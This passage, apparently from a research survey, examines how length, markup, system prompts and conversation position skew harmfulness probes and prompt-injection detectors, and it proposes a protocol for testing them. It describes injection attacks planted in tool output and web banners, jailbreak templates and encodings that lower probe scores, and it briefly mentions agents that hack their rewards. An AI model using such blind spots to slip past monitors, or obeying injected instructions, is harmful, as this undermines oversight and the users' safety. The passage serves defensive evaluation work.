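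Harmful and harmless requests are also hard for probes to tell apart when they share a topic and have similar phrasing. Schwarz (2026) built 70 such pairs in *The Entanglement Wall*. Five harmfulness probes had AUROCs of at least 0.996 on ordinary datasets but only 0.701 to 0.860 on the pairs. With their original thresholds, they flagged 68.6% to 98.6% of the harmless requests in the pairs. We can't tell from these pairs whether the topic or the phrasing caused the false alarms.

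Training classifiers on the pairs themselves raised AUROC on held-out pairs to between 0.980 and 0.995 for three of the models. Balanced training data helped a great deal, as it did in the evaluation-awareness experiment. However, a classifier that only counted words and two-word phrases reached 0.955 with the same training, so differences in wording were still enough to predict many of the labels.

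### Direct evidence on markup

No published experiment seems to have added headings, lists or code fences to a fixed set of requests and measured the effect on a harmfulness probe. The closest is another test by Schwarz, who inserted spaces or underscores into 151 pairs of requests. On Qwen 2.5 32B, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.824 to 0.732 with spaces and to 0.721 with underscores. A control that changed only function words, such as articles and prepositions, left it at 0.821.

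The model could still read the altered text, choosing the harmful request from each pair about 98% of the time. Schwarz then examined the harmful requests that the probe had originally flagged and that the model identified correctly both before and after the change. Inserting spaces moved 37% of these below the threshold, and inserting underscores moved 33%.

The cause is uncertain because the probe used only the first 64 tokens, and the insertions made every request longer than that, so the probe missed the end of each one. The loss met Schwarz's standard for a material effect when the probe read only the last token, but not when it used a mean or a maximum over tokens.

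*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured the effect of markup more directly, for text-only prompt-injection detectors. It tested them on attack-free README files, the descriptions that accompany software projects and usually contain Markdown. Stripping the markup reduced false alarms from 24.6% to 5.6% for one detector and from 9.8% to 4.2% for another. Removing the field names from text in YAML, a format that labels each piece of data, reduced them from 20.0% to 6.7%. Markup was a major source of false alarms for these detectors, but even with it removed, they caught few attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate.

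Liu also found that a detector can miss an attack from its training data when the attack appears in a new layout. One detector, PIGuard, was trained on the exact words of 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed the attacks inside structured tool output, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the ones from its training data, no better than the 55.8% it caught of the others.

Markup doesn't always matter, though. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) tested a detector that identifies AI agents exploiting flaws in how their work is scored. Tags in its input mark each step as a command or an observation. Removing all the tags lowered AUROC from 0.947 to 0.943, and labelling every step as an observation lowered it to 0.941. The tags are a standard part of the detector's input, so they probably gave little indication of which agents had cheated, and the detector would not have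 learned to rely on them.

### What this implies for harmfulness probes

A harmfulness probe's training data probably determines whether markup raises or lowers its score. If code blocks appear mainly in harmless programming questions, a harmful request inside a code block may score too low. If headings and numbered rules appear mainly in jailbreaks, the probe may flag a harmless prompt that uses them. The same markup can therefore raise one probe's score and lower another's, even when both use the same language model.

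Markup at the end of the message probably matters most for a probe that reads one token. In the typing-error study, David and colleagues replaced a final question mark with a full stop, which rotated the activation at the end-of-turn marker by 7.9°, more than a typo ten tokens earlier did. A line that closes a code block sits in the same place as that question mark. Markup earlier in the message should have less effect, but small effects can add up. With two typos 15 or 25 tokens apart, the change in activations after the second was 1.8 to 2.0 times as large as with one. These figures are only a rough guide to markup, because a code fence, unlike a typo, is a familiar symbol with a meaning.

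Markup also adds tokens, so a large table around a short request affects a pooled score as any other added text does.

Stripping markup before scoring takes little compute for a text classifier, but a probe would need a second run of the model on the stripped copy. Stripping can also change the request, since indentation and symbols carry meaning in code. It is more practical to balance the training data, with both harmful and harmless prompts in every layout the probe is likely to encounter, including harmless text laid out like an attack.

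## System prompts, message roles and position in the conversation

Users choose the layout of their own messages, but not the text around them. The operator writes the system prompt, the chat template adds markers, and earlier turns and tool outputs come before the latest request. All of this text can affect later activations, so in the example about the neighbour's flat, even the activation at the question mark depends on the system prompt.

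### What the template's markers collect

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that chat models' refusal decisions rely on the template markers after the user's message, even though these markers are the same in every prompt. They gave six models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families harmful and harmless instructions with matching token lengths. When the instruction was harmful, many attention heads at the last token shifted weight from the instruction to the markers. For example, one head in Llama-3-8B focused on the noun "tea" in a harmless instruction, but on the word "assistant" in the template when the instruction was harmful.

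Leong and colleagues tested whether this shift mattered by replacing the information that attention heads collect from one part of a harmful prompt with information from a harmless prompt. They then used a linear probe at the last token to measure the model's tendency to comply. Replacing what a few important heads collected from the markers had a large effect, while replacing the information from the instruction had a much smaller one. Information about harm therefore seems to travel mainly from the instruction to the markers, and from there to the last token.

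A probe that reads the markers can use this collected information, but it may add little protection against jailbreaks that already work on the model. On Llama-3-8B, Leong and colleagues trained harmfulness probes at the last five template positions in every layer. Jailbreaks that worked on the model made all five positions look less harmful to the probes. When a jailbreak failed, the last few positions looked harmless in the early layers, but by the middle layers they looked about as harmful as they do for a plain harmful request.

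### Message roles

The markers also indicate who wrote each message, so the same request might produce different activations in a user message and in a tool output. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that the style of the text matters more than its markers. They trained linear probes to recognise five roles: system, user, the model's reasoning, its reply, and tool output. For training, they placed the same ordinary web text in each role, so that only the markers differed between roles.

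They then applied these probes to user messages from 200 real conversations in four models. Even when the messages were inside tool markers, the probes gave the user role an average probability of 76% to 88% and the tool role at most 20%. The further a token was from the start of the prompt, the less the probes recognised it as system text, and inserting system markers did not change this.

This suggests that moving a request from a user message to a tool output might change a harmfulness probe's score less than rewriting the request in the style of a document would. This is still a prediction, because Ye and colleagues measured how models represent roles, not harm.

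### The same request with and without a system prompt

To test whether system prompts affect a harmfulness probe, researchers could score the same requests with no system prompt and then with several different ones. No published study seems to report this test. The closest comparison is *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which looks at activations instead of probe scores. It studies safety prompts, which are system prompts that tell a model to avoid harmful answers.

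They wrote 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in pairs that share a verb, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge. The two groups had almost the same average length, 14.0 and 13.8 tokens. They gave these questions to eight chat models with about 7 billion parameters each, without a safety prompt and with each of three safety prompts. For each input, they took the last token's activation at the top layer and plotted it in two dimensions.

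The models' activations for harmful and harmless questions were already easy to separate without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably improve the separation. It moved both groups in similar directions, towards activations associated with refusal. With the safety prompt that Meta wrote for Llama 2, Orca-2 answered 2% of harmful questions, down from 54%, but Llama-2-chat refused 21% of harmless questions, up from 4%.

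If a system prompt moves all activations by the same amount, it adds the same number to every linear score s. Suppose that, without a system prompt, a harmful request has s = 0.6 and a harmless one has s = −0.5. Then σ(s) is 0.65 and 0.38, and a probe with a threshold of 0.5 classifies both correctly. If a safety prompt adds 1 to both scores, σ(s) for the harmless request rises to 0.62, which is a false alarm. If the probe was instead trained with the safety prompt and gave the original scores with it present, removing the prompt would lower both scores by 1. σ(s) for the harmful request would then fall to 0.40, and the probe would miss it. Neither shift changes the order of the scores, so AUROC would not reveal the problem.

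Real shifts are unlikely to be this uniform. Zheng and colleagues judged the separation by eye from plots that leave out most of the activation. Safety prompts are also about harm, so they may have a stronger effect than a system prompt that gives the date or describes a shopping assistant. The size of the shift could also depend on which token the probe reads. A probe that reads the last token before the reply partly measures refusal, which safety prompts are meant to increase.

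If a probe pools over every token, it also scores the system prompt. A safety prompt that lists weapons and drugs could contain the highest-scoring tokens in the conversation, and a probe that uses the maximum score might flag every user. Pooling only over the user's tokens avoids this, though the system prompt can still change those tokens' activations.

### How the training prompts shape the direction

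The text around the training examples can also affect which direction a probe learns. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured this for evaluation awareness, not harmfulness. Researchers usually find this direction by subtracting the average activation on prompts that suggest ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce a test. Noël wrote six versions of each framing and tested all 36 pairs with the same task text.

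In ten models, the direction depended heavily on the framing and hardly at all on the tasks. Two directions built with the same pair of framings on different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, an angle of about 2°. With different pairs of framings, the average similarity was 0.37, or about 68°. Reading only the last token gave nearly the same result, with a similarity of 0.35 between framings.

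The choice of framing can reverse a study's conclusion. Noël tested four sizes of Qwen2.5, keeping the test framing fixed and changing only the ordinary-use framing. Depending on the ordinary-use framing, the correlation between model size and measured evaluation awareness ranged from −0.82 to +0.94.

Results also depended on whether the same prompt text was in a system message or a user message. Noël compared published scores for the four Qwen2.5 models with the scores the same method produces when the labels are random. One model was clearly above this random baseline when the text was in a system message, and two others were clearly above it when the text was in a user message. None was clearly above it in both cases. For the smallest model, the published score was 0.211, and the random baseline was 0.148 with one placement and 0.206 with the other.

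The 68° angle probably overstates the problem for harmfulness probes. Noël used the same tasks on both sides of the subtraction, so only the framings could produce a direction. When a harmfulness probe is trained, the requests differ between the two groups, and a system prompt shared by both would largely cancel out. A probe can also remain useful after the direction rotates. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that further training rotated a model's harm direction by up to 35°, yet a probe trained on the original model kept a similar AUROC.

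The risk is greater if the surrounding text differs between the classes. For example, if only the harmful examples come with a safety prompt, the probe could learn to detect that prompt. The classes can also differ in simpler ways. Noël found that length alone separated harmful from harmless instructions in a dataset from an earlier refusal study with an AUROC of 0.799. Using counts of individual words raised the AUROC to 0.993.

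### Text in the assistant's turn

Some services let the caller write the beginning of the assistant's reply, which the model then continues. This is called prefilling. The user might ask only for help with an article, while the prefilled text is the start of an explanation of how to open a neighbour's lock.

A probe that reads the last user token can't take into account any text after that token, including anything harmful in the model's reply, because later text never changes an earlier activation. Better training data or a different threshold can't fix this.

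Moving the read position past the prefilled text makes detection possible but doesn't guarantee it. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) argues that a defence that compares an activation at one layer with a region typical of harmless prompts must miss any attack whose activation falls inside that region, even if it checks again at every token. This is true almost by definition, and it doesn't show how easily an attacker could produce such an activation. Mitra concludes that a monitor should keep reading as the model writes its reply. The paper's experiments can't support this conclusion because, according to a notice from November 2026, errors in the evaluation code invalidated the results.

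Leong and colleagues provide some evidence that a harmfulness probe can also score replies. They applied probes trained at the end of the template in Llama-3-8B to the first 50 tokens of the model's replies. Probes from the middle layers still distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones fairly accurately. However, the two groups answered different instructions, so differences in topic may have helped the probes tell them apart.

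### Banners on a web page

A probe can also use a message's position as a shortcut for predicting the label. The best evidence comes from detectors of prompt injection in agents, which read web pages, emails or files as they work through a task in many steps. Attacks in this data tend to arrive at particular steps and to add text, so a probe may learn to recognise the step or the extra length instead of the attack.

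In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied one agent, the image-and-text model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 80 recorded browsing sessions. They added banners containing malicious instructions to screenshots and trained a linear probe to distinguish the affected steps from clean ones. They then changed only the banner's content, keeping its position and size the same, and tested the same probe again.

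| Banner content | AUROC against clean steps | AUROC of malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | |
| Gibberish of the same length | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured box without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe detected gibberish as well as it detected attacks and could not tell the two apart, so it reacted mostly to the presence of text in a banner. The 0.718 for harmless instructions suggests that the text's meaning also had some effect, but Li and colleagues used only five such instructions. They also had only 20 test sessions, and the 95% interval for the gibberish comparison is wide, from 0.327 to 0.647.

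For attacks hidden in page text or tool output, Li and colleagues compared the probe with a classifier that used only four numbers, including the step number and the prompt's length. The classifier had an AUROC of 1.000, while the probe had 0.705 for page text and 0.771 for tool output. The classifier's perfect score is an artefact, because one of its four numbers was the difference in length between the prompt and its clean version, which is zero for every clean step and positive for every attack. A monitor in real use couldn't calculate this difference because it would have no clean version of the prompt.

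### Seven numbers that nearly match a probe

Kale and Vishwanath extended this work to six text-only agents and avoided that artefact. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a bank, an office workspace, Slack and a travel-booking service. In each run, an agent calls tools to carry out a user's task, such as paying a bill. The six models came from the Qwen, Nemotron, gpt-oss and Gemma families, and each model produced about 23,000 runs.

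Just before each of the agent's actions, the standard probes read the last token before the reply and estimated whether the latest tool output contained an injection. All the harmless training examples came from other moments in the attacked runs.

Kale and Vishwanath then trained a classifier that never looked at the model or at the words in the conversation. It used seven numbers:

- the step number
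- the number of messages so far
- the number of tool outputs so far
- whether the latest message was a tool output
- the length of the whole prompt
- the length of the latest tool output
- the total length of all tool outputs

The classifier's AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 in familiar applications, where it had trained on different tasks, and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. The standard probes scored only slightly higher, at 0.97 to 1.00. With only the first four numbers, which describe position, the classifier reached 0.80 to 0.86. A near-perfect score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a probe recognises injections.

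### Five cases at the same moment

To find out what the probes had learned, Kale and Vishwanath created five versions of the same moment. In one example, the agent has just opened a bill that the user wants to pay:

- **Real attack:** the bill contains a formatted block, addressed to the agent and signed with the user's name, that asks for a transfer to the attacker.
- **Plain-text attack:** the bill contains the same request without the formatting.
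- **Clean twin:** the bill contains no added text.
- **Harmless look-alike:** the formatted block says only that a planning review has moved to Friday.
- **Harmless instruction:** a plain sentence asks a human reader to bring a laptop to a workshop.

A good probe flags only the two attacks. The seven-number classifier's AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 against clean twins, staying above chance because an injection still makes the text longer. The standard probes did better, with a median AUROC of 0.87 in familiar applications, so they had learned something about the injections. But at the default threshold of 0.5, they also flagged most of the harmless cases.

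| Case | Should be flagged? | Familiar applications: standard probe | Familiar applications: matched training | New applications: standard probe | New applications: matched training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-text attack | Yes | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
| Clean twin | No | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | No | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | No | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |

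These figures are medians over the six models. "Matched training" refers to a second set of probes. For these, Kale and Vishwanath added clean twins, look-alikes and ordinary moments from attack-free runs to the training data as harmless examples, and plain-text attacks as positive examples.

These probes also used a different method for fitting the weights, but that explains only a small part of the improvement. With the new method and the old data, probes still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes in familiar applications. The improvement would not have shown up on the usual test, because all the probes scored close to 1.00 on it.

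### What twins and look-alikes each remove

Kale and Vishwanath also added the new training examples one kind at a time. The table shows the median share of harmless cases that the probes flagged in familiar applications.

| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard data | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| + clean moments from other positions | 45% | 94% | 80% |
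| + clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| + look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| + clean twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 26% |
| + all additions | 17% | 11% | 33% |

Adding clean twins removed most of the false alarms linked to position in the conversation, but the probes still flagged 89% of look-alikes. Adding look-alikes nearly solved the formatting problem but left many false alarms on twins. Only adding both stopped the probes from relying on position and formatting. Clean examples from other positions helped much less than the same number of clean twins, so the improvement depended on having clean examples from the same positions as the attacks.

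Kale and Vishwanath say that twins remove position as a shortcut, but twins also match the attack in the kind of text the agent has just read. Results from a word-counting classifier suggest that this matters too. The classifier received only the latest tool output, so it had no direct information about position, yet with the standard training data it flagged 51% of clean twins in familiar applications. Bills and similar files may have appeared in that data mostly with an injection, so an ordinary bill could look suspicious. With the matched data, it flagged 8% of clean twins and 4% of look-alikes. Twins are useful either way, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from position alone.

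The formatting fix also worked best on the format used in training. Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other formats, one of which simply starts with "TODO:". The probe had seen these formats only in attacks. In familiar applications, matched training reduced false alarms on the notices from 92% to 49%, compared with 11% for look-alikes in the training format.

### Where the advantage shrinks

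In new applications, the probes with matched training still raised few false alarms, but they caught only 58% of plain-text attacks at the default threshold. This was partly because their scores were lower overall, which made the threshold too high. When Kale and Vishwanath instead set each probe's threshold to flag 5% of clean twins, matched training raised the share of real attacks caught from 30% to 82% on Gemma-4-31B, made no difference on gpt-oss-20b, and slightly lowered the share on the two Nemotron models.

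A strict threshold hides much of the problem with standard probes. Kale and Vishwanath estimated how many tool outputs each probe would send to a slower second check if 1% of all outputs contained attacks. At the default threshold in familiar applications, the standard probe would send 315,000 of every million outputs and the matched probe 74,000. With a threshold that flagged 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, the standard probe would send 20,000 and the matched probe 21,000. At this stricter threshold, most clean twins scored too low for either probe to flag them.

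At that strict threshold, the matched probe stopped a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the standard probe. Most of this gain came from the new fitting method, which reached 91% with the standard data. In new applications, when the threshold was set to flag 1% of each application's own normal tool outputs, the standard probe stopped 87% of these attacks and the matched probe stopped 74%. An operator who can set a threshold on real traffic may therefore gain little from matched training, or even detect fewer attacks.

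That conclusion depends on what normal traffic contains. The strict thresholds were set on AgentDojo's ordinary tool outputs, but real emails and documents may contain more instructions to human readers. Kale and Vishwanath estimated the effect for new applications, using the threshold from the training applications. If half of the normal tool outputs contained a harmless instruction, the standard probe would send 202,000 of every million outputs to the second check, and the matched probe would send 94,000.

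All the results come from one benchmark, AgentDojo. It reuses the same attacker account or email address within each application, so probes may have recognised some attacks in familiar applications by those details. Every run also used the same system prompt, because the software listed four named prompts but defined only the default one. The results therefore don't show whether a probe trained under one system prompt works under another. The study also did not test attackers who try to evade the probes.

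*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) tested the same kind of injection probe on different data. The 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts all had the same prompt layout, a task followed by external content. The probe's AUROC was 0.836 on a Qwen model and 0.683 on a Gemma model. Its developers had reported 0.96 to 0.98 on another Qwen model. Matching the layout may explain some of the difference. But Gupta and Tembey also adapted the method to a new setting and strengthened some attacks that had failed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the layout.

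### From injections to harmful requests

The position shortcut could affect a harmfulness probe if its training data has the same structure. Suppose a builder collects five-turn conversations in which the user asks for something harmful only in the last turn, then labels that turn harmful and the first four harmless. The turn number alone would then give an AUROC of 1. A probe that learned this shortcut would raise false alarms on long harmless conversations and miss harmful requests in the first message. The same problem could arise if harmful examples come from multi-turn jailbreaks and harmless ones from single questions.

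The effect is unlikely to be the same size for harmfulness probes. Whether a sentence is an injection depends on who wrote it and what the user asked for. "Send the money to this account" is an ordinary request from the user but an attack if hidden in a bill. A request for help with a burglary is usually harmful whoever wrote it, so a harmfulness probe can learn more from the words themselves and may rely less on position. The 80% false-alarm rate on clean twins also reflects AgentDojo's predictable structure. Li and colleagues suggest applying their controls to probes for jailbreak refusal, which would be closer to a direct test.

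Training on matched pairs of requests greatly improved Schwarz's results, which is some evidence that matched training can help harmfulness probes. A look-alike for a harmfulness probe would be a harmless request inside a jailbreak template, which is the control missing from Doda's experiment. Clean twins are harder to make because removing a harmful request may leave nothing to score, whereas removing an injection leaves a normal conversation. The builder therefore has to replace the harmful request with a harmless one that fits the same place.

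Earlier messages can also change what a request means. "How long does it usually take?" is harmless after a question about baking bread but not after one about breaking into a flat. A harmfulness probe should respond to that difference, and one trained to ignore the conversation entirely would miss some harmful requests. The training data needs to include long harmless conversations, harmful requests that appear early in a conversation, and follow-up questions labelled by their meaning in context.

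## How to test a probe by changing only length, format or position

An operator can measure how strongly a probe responds to length, format or position by scoring several versions of each request that differ only in that feature. This requires a trained probe, a threshold and a few hundred requests, but no retraining.

### Building the prompts

JailbreakBench is a convenient source because its harmful and harmless requests are already paired by theme. The probe must not have trained on these requests or on close copies of them. The test then has five steps:

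1. Score every request as a plain user message with no system prompt, and record the raw score s.
2. Use a script to make one change to every request, harmful and harmless alike, without altering the request's words.
3. Score the changed prompts and store each result next to the plain score for the same request.
4. Repeat this for each feature, then for pairs of features.
5. Run a baseline that never sees the model on all the same prompts.

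| Feature | Versions to compare | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Request followed by 0, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 tokens of harmless text | Request, layout, system prompt |
| Markup | Plain text, a bullet point under a heading, a code block | Words of the request |
| System prompt | None, a shopping assistant's prompt, a safety prompt | User's message |
| Place | Request before, in the middle of, or after the same harmless text | Request and surrounding text |

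If you change only the harmful prompts, a probe can separate them from the harmless ones by detecting the change. Luo and colleagues showed this with encodings such as base64, which turn text into strings of unfamiliar characters. Their harmfulness score had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89 when they encoded only the harmful prompts. When they encoded both classes, the AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, so the score had detected the encoding and not the harm.

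A baseline can show whether the script changes harmful and harmless prompts differently. It could be a small classifier that uses only the number of characters, the number of markup symbols, and the request's position in the prompt. If the script treats both classes alike, the baseline should do no better on the changed prompts than on the plain ones. Luo and colleagues used a measure of how varied a prompt's characters are, which had an AUROC of 0.513 on ordinary prompts but at least 0.997 when only the harmful ones were encoded. If the baseline's AUROC is already above 0.5 on plain requests, the requests themselves differ in length or style, and a length-stratified permutation test can show whether the probe detects anything more.

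Changing one feature at a time matters because many real attacks combine several. In the attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested, requests are written in look-alike letters and placed in a template that describes the encoding. To separate the two changes, they also measured how often chat models refused requests written in ordinary text inside the template. On Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate for harmful requests exceeded the rate for harmless ones by 0.83 in plain text, by 0.16 with the template alone, and not at all with both changes. On Qwen2.5-7B, the gaps were 0.82, 0.80 and 0.55. The template caused most of the drop on Llama, while the altered letters caused most of it on Qwen. Testing only the complete attack would not have shown this difference.

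Testing one feature at a time can still miss failures that occur only when two features change together. Suppose a harmful request scores 2.0 in plain text, 1.4 with markup and 1.2 with padding. If the effects simply add up, the request with both should score 0.6, and the probe would still catch it at a threshold of 0. If it actually scores −0.3, the probe misses a prompt we would have expected it to catch based on the separate tests.

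Varying a prompt's length and its share of harmful text independently can also separate the effect of length from that of dilution. Ghorbanpour and Fraser varied both, along with whether the harmful text came at the beginning, middle or end. With the share fixed at 5%, a 600-token prompt contains 30 harmful tokens and a 6,000-token prompt contains 300. In the padding test above, the request stays the same size, so its share falls as the prompt grows. If a probe's score drops in the padding test but not when the share is fixed, the cause is probably dilution.

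### The harm effect, the format effect and their interaction

For any one change, the test produces four average scores. Let m(harmful, plain) be the mean score of the harmful requests in plain text, and so on for the other three groups. With Markdown as the change:

- Harm effect = ½ × {[m(harmful, plain) − m(harmless, plain)] + [m(harmful, markdown) − m(harmless, markdown)]}
- Format effect = ½ × {[m(harmless, markdown) − m(harmless, plain)] + [m(harmful, markdown) − m(harmful, plain)]}
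- Interaction = [m(harmful, markdown) − m(harmless, markdown)] − [m(harmful, plain) − m(harmless, plain)]

The harm effect is the average gap between harmful and harmless requests, and the format effect is the average change that Markdown causes. The interaction is the amount by which Markdown widens or narrows the gap. Suppose the means are as follows:

| | Plain | Markdown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
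| Harmless | −2.0 | −0.8 | +1.2 |
| Harmful | 2.0 | 2.4 | +0.4 |
| Gap | 4.0 | 3.2 | −0.8 |

The harm effect is ½ × (4.0 + 3.2) = 3.6, the format effect is ½ × (1.2 + 0.4) = 0.8, and the interaction is 3.2 − 4.0 = −0.8. Markdown raises the harmless group's scores by 1.2 and the harmful group's by 0.4, so the gap between them shrinks from 4.0 to 3.2.

Luo and colleagues applied these formulas to JailbreakBench, with jailbreak templates as the change. For their main score, which runs from 0 to 1, the harm effect was 0.521, the template effect was −0.094 and the interaction was −0.257. These values imply that the templates lowered the scores of harmful requests by about 0.22 and raised those of harmless requests by about 0.03. AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.803. A second score, computed from the model's attention without inserting any tokens, had a template effect of only 0.031, but its interaction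 was −0.338 and its AUROC fell from 0.945 to 0.751. The format effect can be near zero even when AUROC drops sharply, because opposite changes in the two classes cancel out.

For a linear probe, the calculation should use the raw score s, not the probability σ(s). The logistic function flattens out at both ends, so adding 1 to s raises σ(s) by 0.23 when s is 0 but by only 0.01 when s is 4. A uniform shift in s would therefore look like an interaction in σ(s).

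### What recalibration can and cannot correct

If Markdown added exactly 0.8 to every score, subtracting 0.8 from the scores of Markdown prompts, or raising their threshold by 0.8, would restore the original decisions. This works only if the operator knows which prompts to correct. A script can recognise a code block or count tokens, but it may not recognise a new role-play template. If the operator can't tell which prompts use Markdown, plain and Markdown prompts have to share one threshold, and the shift causes errors even though the ranking within each format is unchanged.

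No such correction recovers separation lost through an interaction. Suppose the scores in all four groups of the example are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5. In plain text, AUROC is 0.97, and a threshold that flags 1% of harmless requests catches 63% of harmful ones. In Markdown, AUROC is 0.93, and even a new threshold that flags 1% of harmless Markdown requests catches only 42% of harmful ones. Multiplying the Markdown scores by 1.25 would bring the gap back to 4.0 but also widen the spread by the same factor, leaving the order of the prompts unchanged.

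An interaction between means doesn't always reduce separation. If Markdown also reduced the standard deviation from 1.5 to 1.2, the two groups would overlap exactly as much as before, and rescaling would correct everything. The operator should therefore calculate AUROC separately within each format. If AUROC has fallen within a format, the probe needs new weights or a different read position, since the activations may still contain the missing information.

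Recalibration can also make probabilities less accurate when the correction is fitted on one kind of prompt and applied to another. Luo and colleagues fitted a correction on their original prompts, then applied it to prompts they had translated out of English and back. The score ranked the translated prompts very well, with an AUROC of 0.987, but the correction raised the average error in its probabilities from 0.041 to 0.171.

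### What to report

The **paired shift** is the average difference between each request's changed score and its plain score, divided by the harm effect. In the example, it is 0.8/3.6, or 22%, with 33% for harmless requests and 11% for harmful ones. Dividing by the harm effect makes probes with different score scales comparable. The results should also include the spread of the individual differences and the average for each source of requests, since an overall average can hide opposite shifts, as it did in the suffix experiments by David and Fomin.

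One useful measure is the share of decisions that flip, meaning requests that the probe flags in one version but not in the other. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured flips in five text guardrails, not probes. Adding five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests flipped 10.9% of verdicts on average, and 72% of the flips were from right to wrong. The direction needs reporting because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the overall error rate.

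Verdicts are most likely to flip for requests that originally scored close to the threshold, so it helps to group requests by their original score. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) did this for six text guardrails, using prompts reworded without changing their meaning. Between 36% and 75% of confidently unsafe verdicts flipped, compared with less than 1% of confidently safe ones. Some of the unsafe figures are exactly 50% or 75%, which suggests that those groups were small, but flips from a confident verdict are hard to dismiss as borderline cases.

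Some flips are computational noise. When Zhang and colleagues reran the same prompts without random sampling, 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal verdicts changed, because different batches of prompts led to slightly different rounding. A probe doesn't depend on generated text, so its noise should be smaller. Scoring the unchanged prompts twice would measure this noise.

McNemar's test is a simple way to compare the number of flips from harmful to harmless with the number from harmless to harmful. If a change had no systematic effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. Five flips, all in the same direction, give a two-sided p-value of 2 × (1/2)^5, or about 0.06, and seven give about 0.016. A test with 100 requests may therefore produce too few flips to establish a small effect.

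**Errors at a fixed threshold.** The operator should choose the threshold on plain harmless prompts, keep it for every version, and report the miss rate and false-alarm rate for each. Choosing a new threshold for each version then shows how much recalibration could reduce these errors. Luo and colleagues set a threshold to flag about 1% of harmless prompts from their original source. On WildJailbreak, it caught 3% of harmful prompts. The best threshold for that dataset would have caught 25%, a large improvement that still missed most of the attacks.

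A hundred harmless requests are too few to measure a 1% false-alarm rate. In Zhang and colleagues' study, one model refused one of 100 harmless requests, and the 95% interval for its refusal rate ran from 0% to 5%. An operator who cares about rates this low needs thousands of harmless requests, or must also report results at a looser threshold.

**Intervals that resample whole requests.** Two hundred requests in ten versions produce 2,000 scores, but the versions of one request tend to succeed or fail together. The bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, has to respect this:

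1. Draw 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests at random, with replacement, and keep all ten versions of each.
2. Recalculate the harm effect, the format effect, the interaction and the error rates.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling individual versions would usually make the results look more certain than they are. Luo and colleagues tested how well their score predicted successful jailbreaks across several models, attacks and judges. Their 23 results all used the same pool of 200 requests, and they estimated that these were worth about 2.5 independent results. Kale and Vishwanath resampled both user tasks and attacker tasks, because each appeared in many test cases. On Gemma-4-31B in familiar applications, their matched training stopped 12.5 points more of the successful attacks than standard training did, but the interval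 was −12.8 to +42.3.

Paired results also depend on careful records. Zhang and colleagues kept individual verdicts for only one of three conditions, so they had to use wider intervals that ignored the pairing. Luo and colleagues found that a program that resumed interrupted runs had assigned some scores and replies to the wrong requests in 5 of 12 sets of results. They fixed this by matching records by request identifier instead of order.

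### When a change alters the request

A script can keep every word of a prompt and still change what the user wants. If it puts the question about the neighbour's flat in a code block under the heading "Review this text", the user is now asking for a review of the question rather than an answer, so a lower score would be correct. To check for this, reviewers who haven't seen the original can read each version and say what the user is asking for and whether it is harmful. The results should exclude pairs that fail this check and include the number that failed in each class.

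A language model can do some of this checking. In the typing-error study by David and colleagues, a model judged that 94.6% of the altered prompts kept their intent. The remaining 5.4% could matter when the measured effect is a few percentage points.

The probed model must also still be able to read the request. Zhang and colleagues replaced ordinary letters with bold mathematical ones. Mistral-7B refused every request, harmful or harmless, but it couldn't decode the text, so they didn't count this as a failure to recognise harm. Asking the model to repeat the request in plain text is a quick way to check that it can read it.

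Some changes, such as a more formal tone, need a language model to rewrite the prompt, and rewriting has side effects. Devbunova had to remove answers that the rewriting model had added. In *RATE*, a study of reward models, which score the quality of a reply, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors, whatever it was asked to change. They therefore rewrite each text twice. To test tone, the model would first make a casual prompt formal, then make the formal version casual again. Comparing the two rewrites cancels out the typo correction because it affects both.

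The method assumes that the side effects are the same in both directions and that they simply add to the intended change's effect on the score. The second assumption is a weakness here, because typing errors might affect a probe more in one tone than in the other.

### When a change brings another with it

Markup adds tokens, so a lower score on the Markdown version might come from its length. A third version controls for length by replacing the markup with plain text of the same token count in the same place. The difference between the Markdown version and this control is a better estimate of the effect of markup. But no filler is completely neutral. Coherent text and meaningless padding had opposite effects in Biswas's tests, so the control needs at least two kinds of filler.

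She et al. varied the number of Wikipedia passages in the prompt from one to ten to test whether the amount of added text mattered, or only its presence. One passage caused most of the flips in the guardrails' judgments and further passages added few, so length was probably not the main cause. Replacing relevant passages with random ones reduced flips in three guardrails and increased them in two. The experiment didn't isolate a main cause, and the template around the passages, which was also new to the guardrails, could have contributed.

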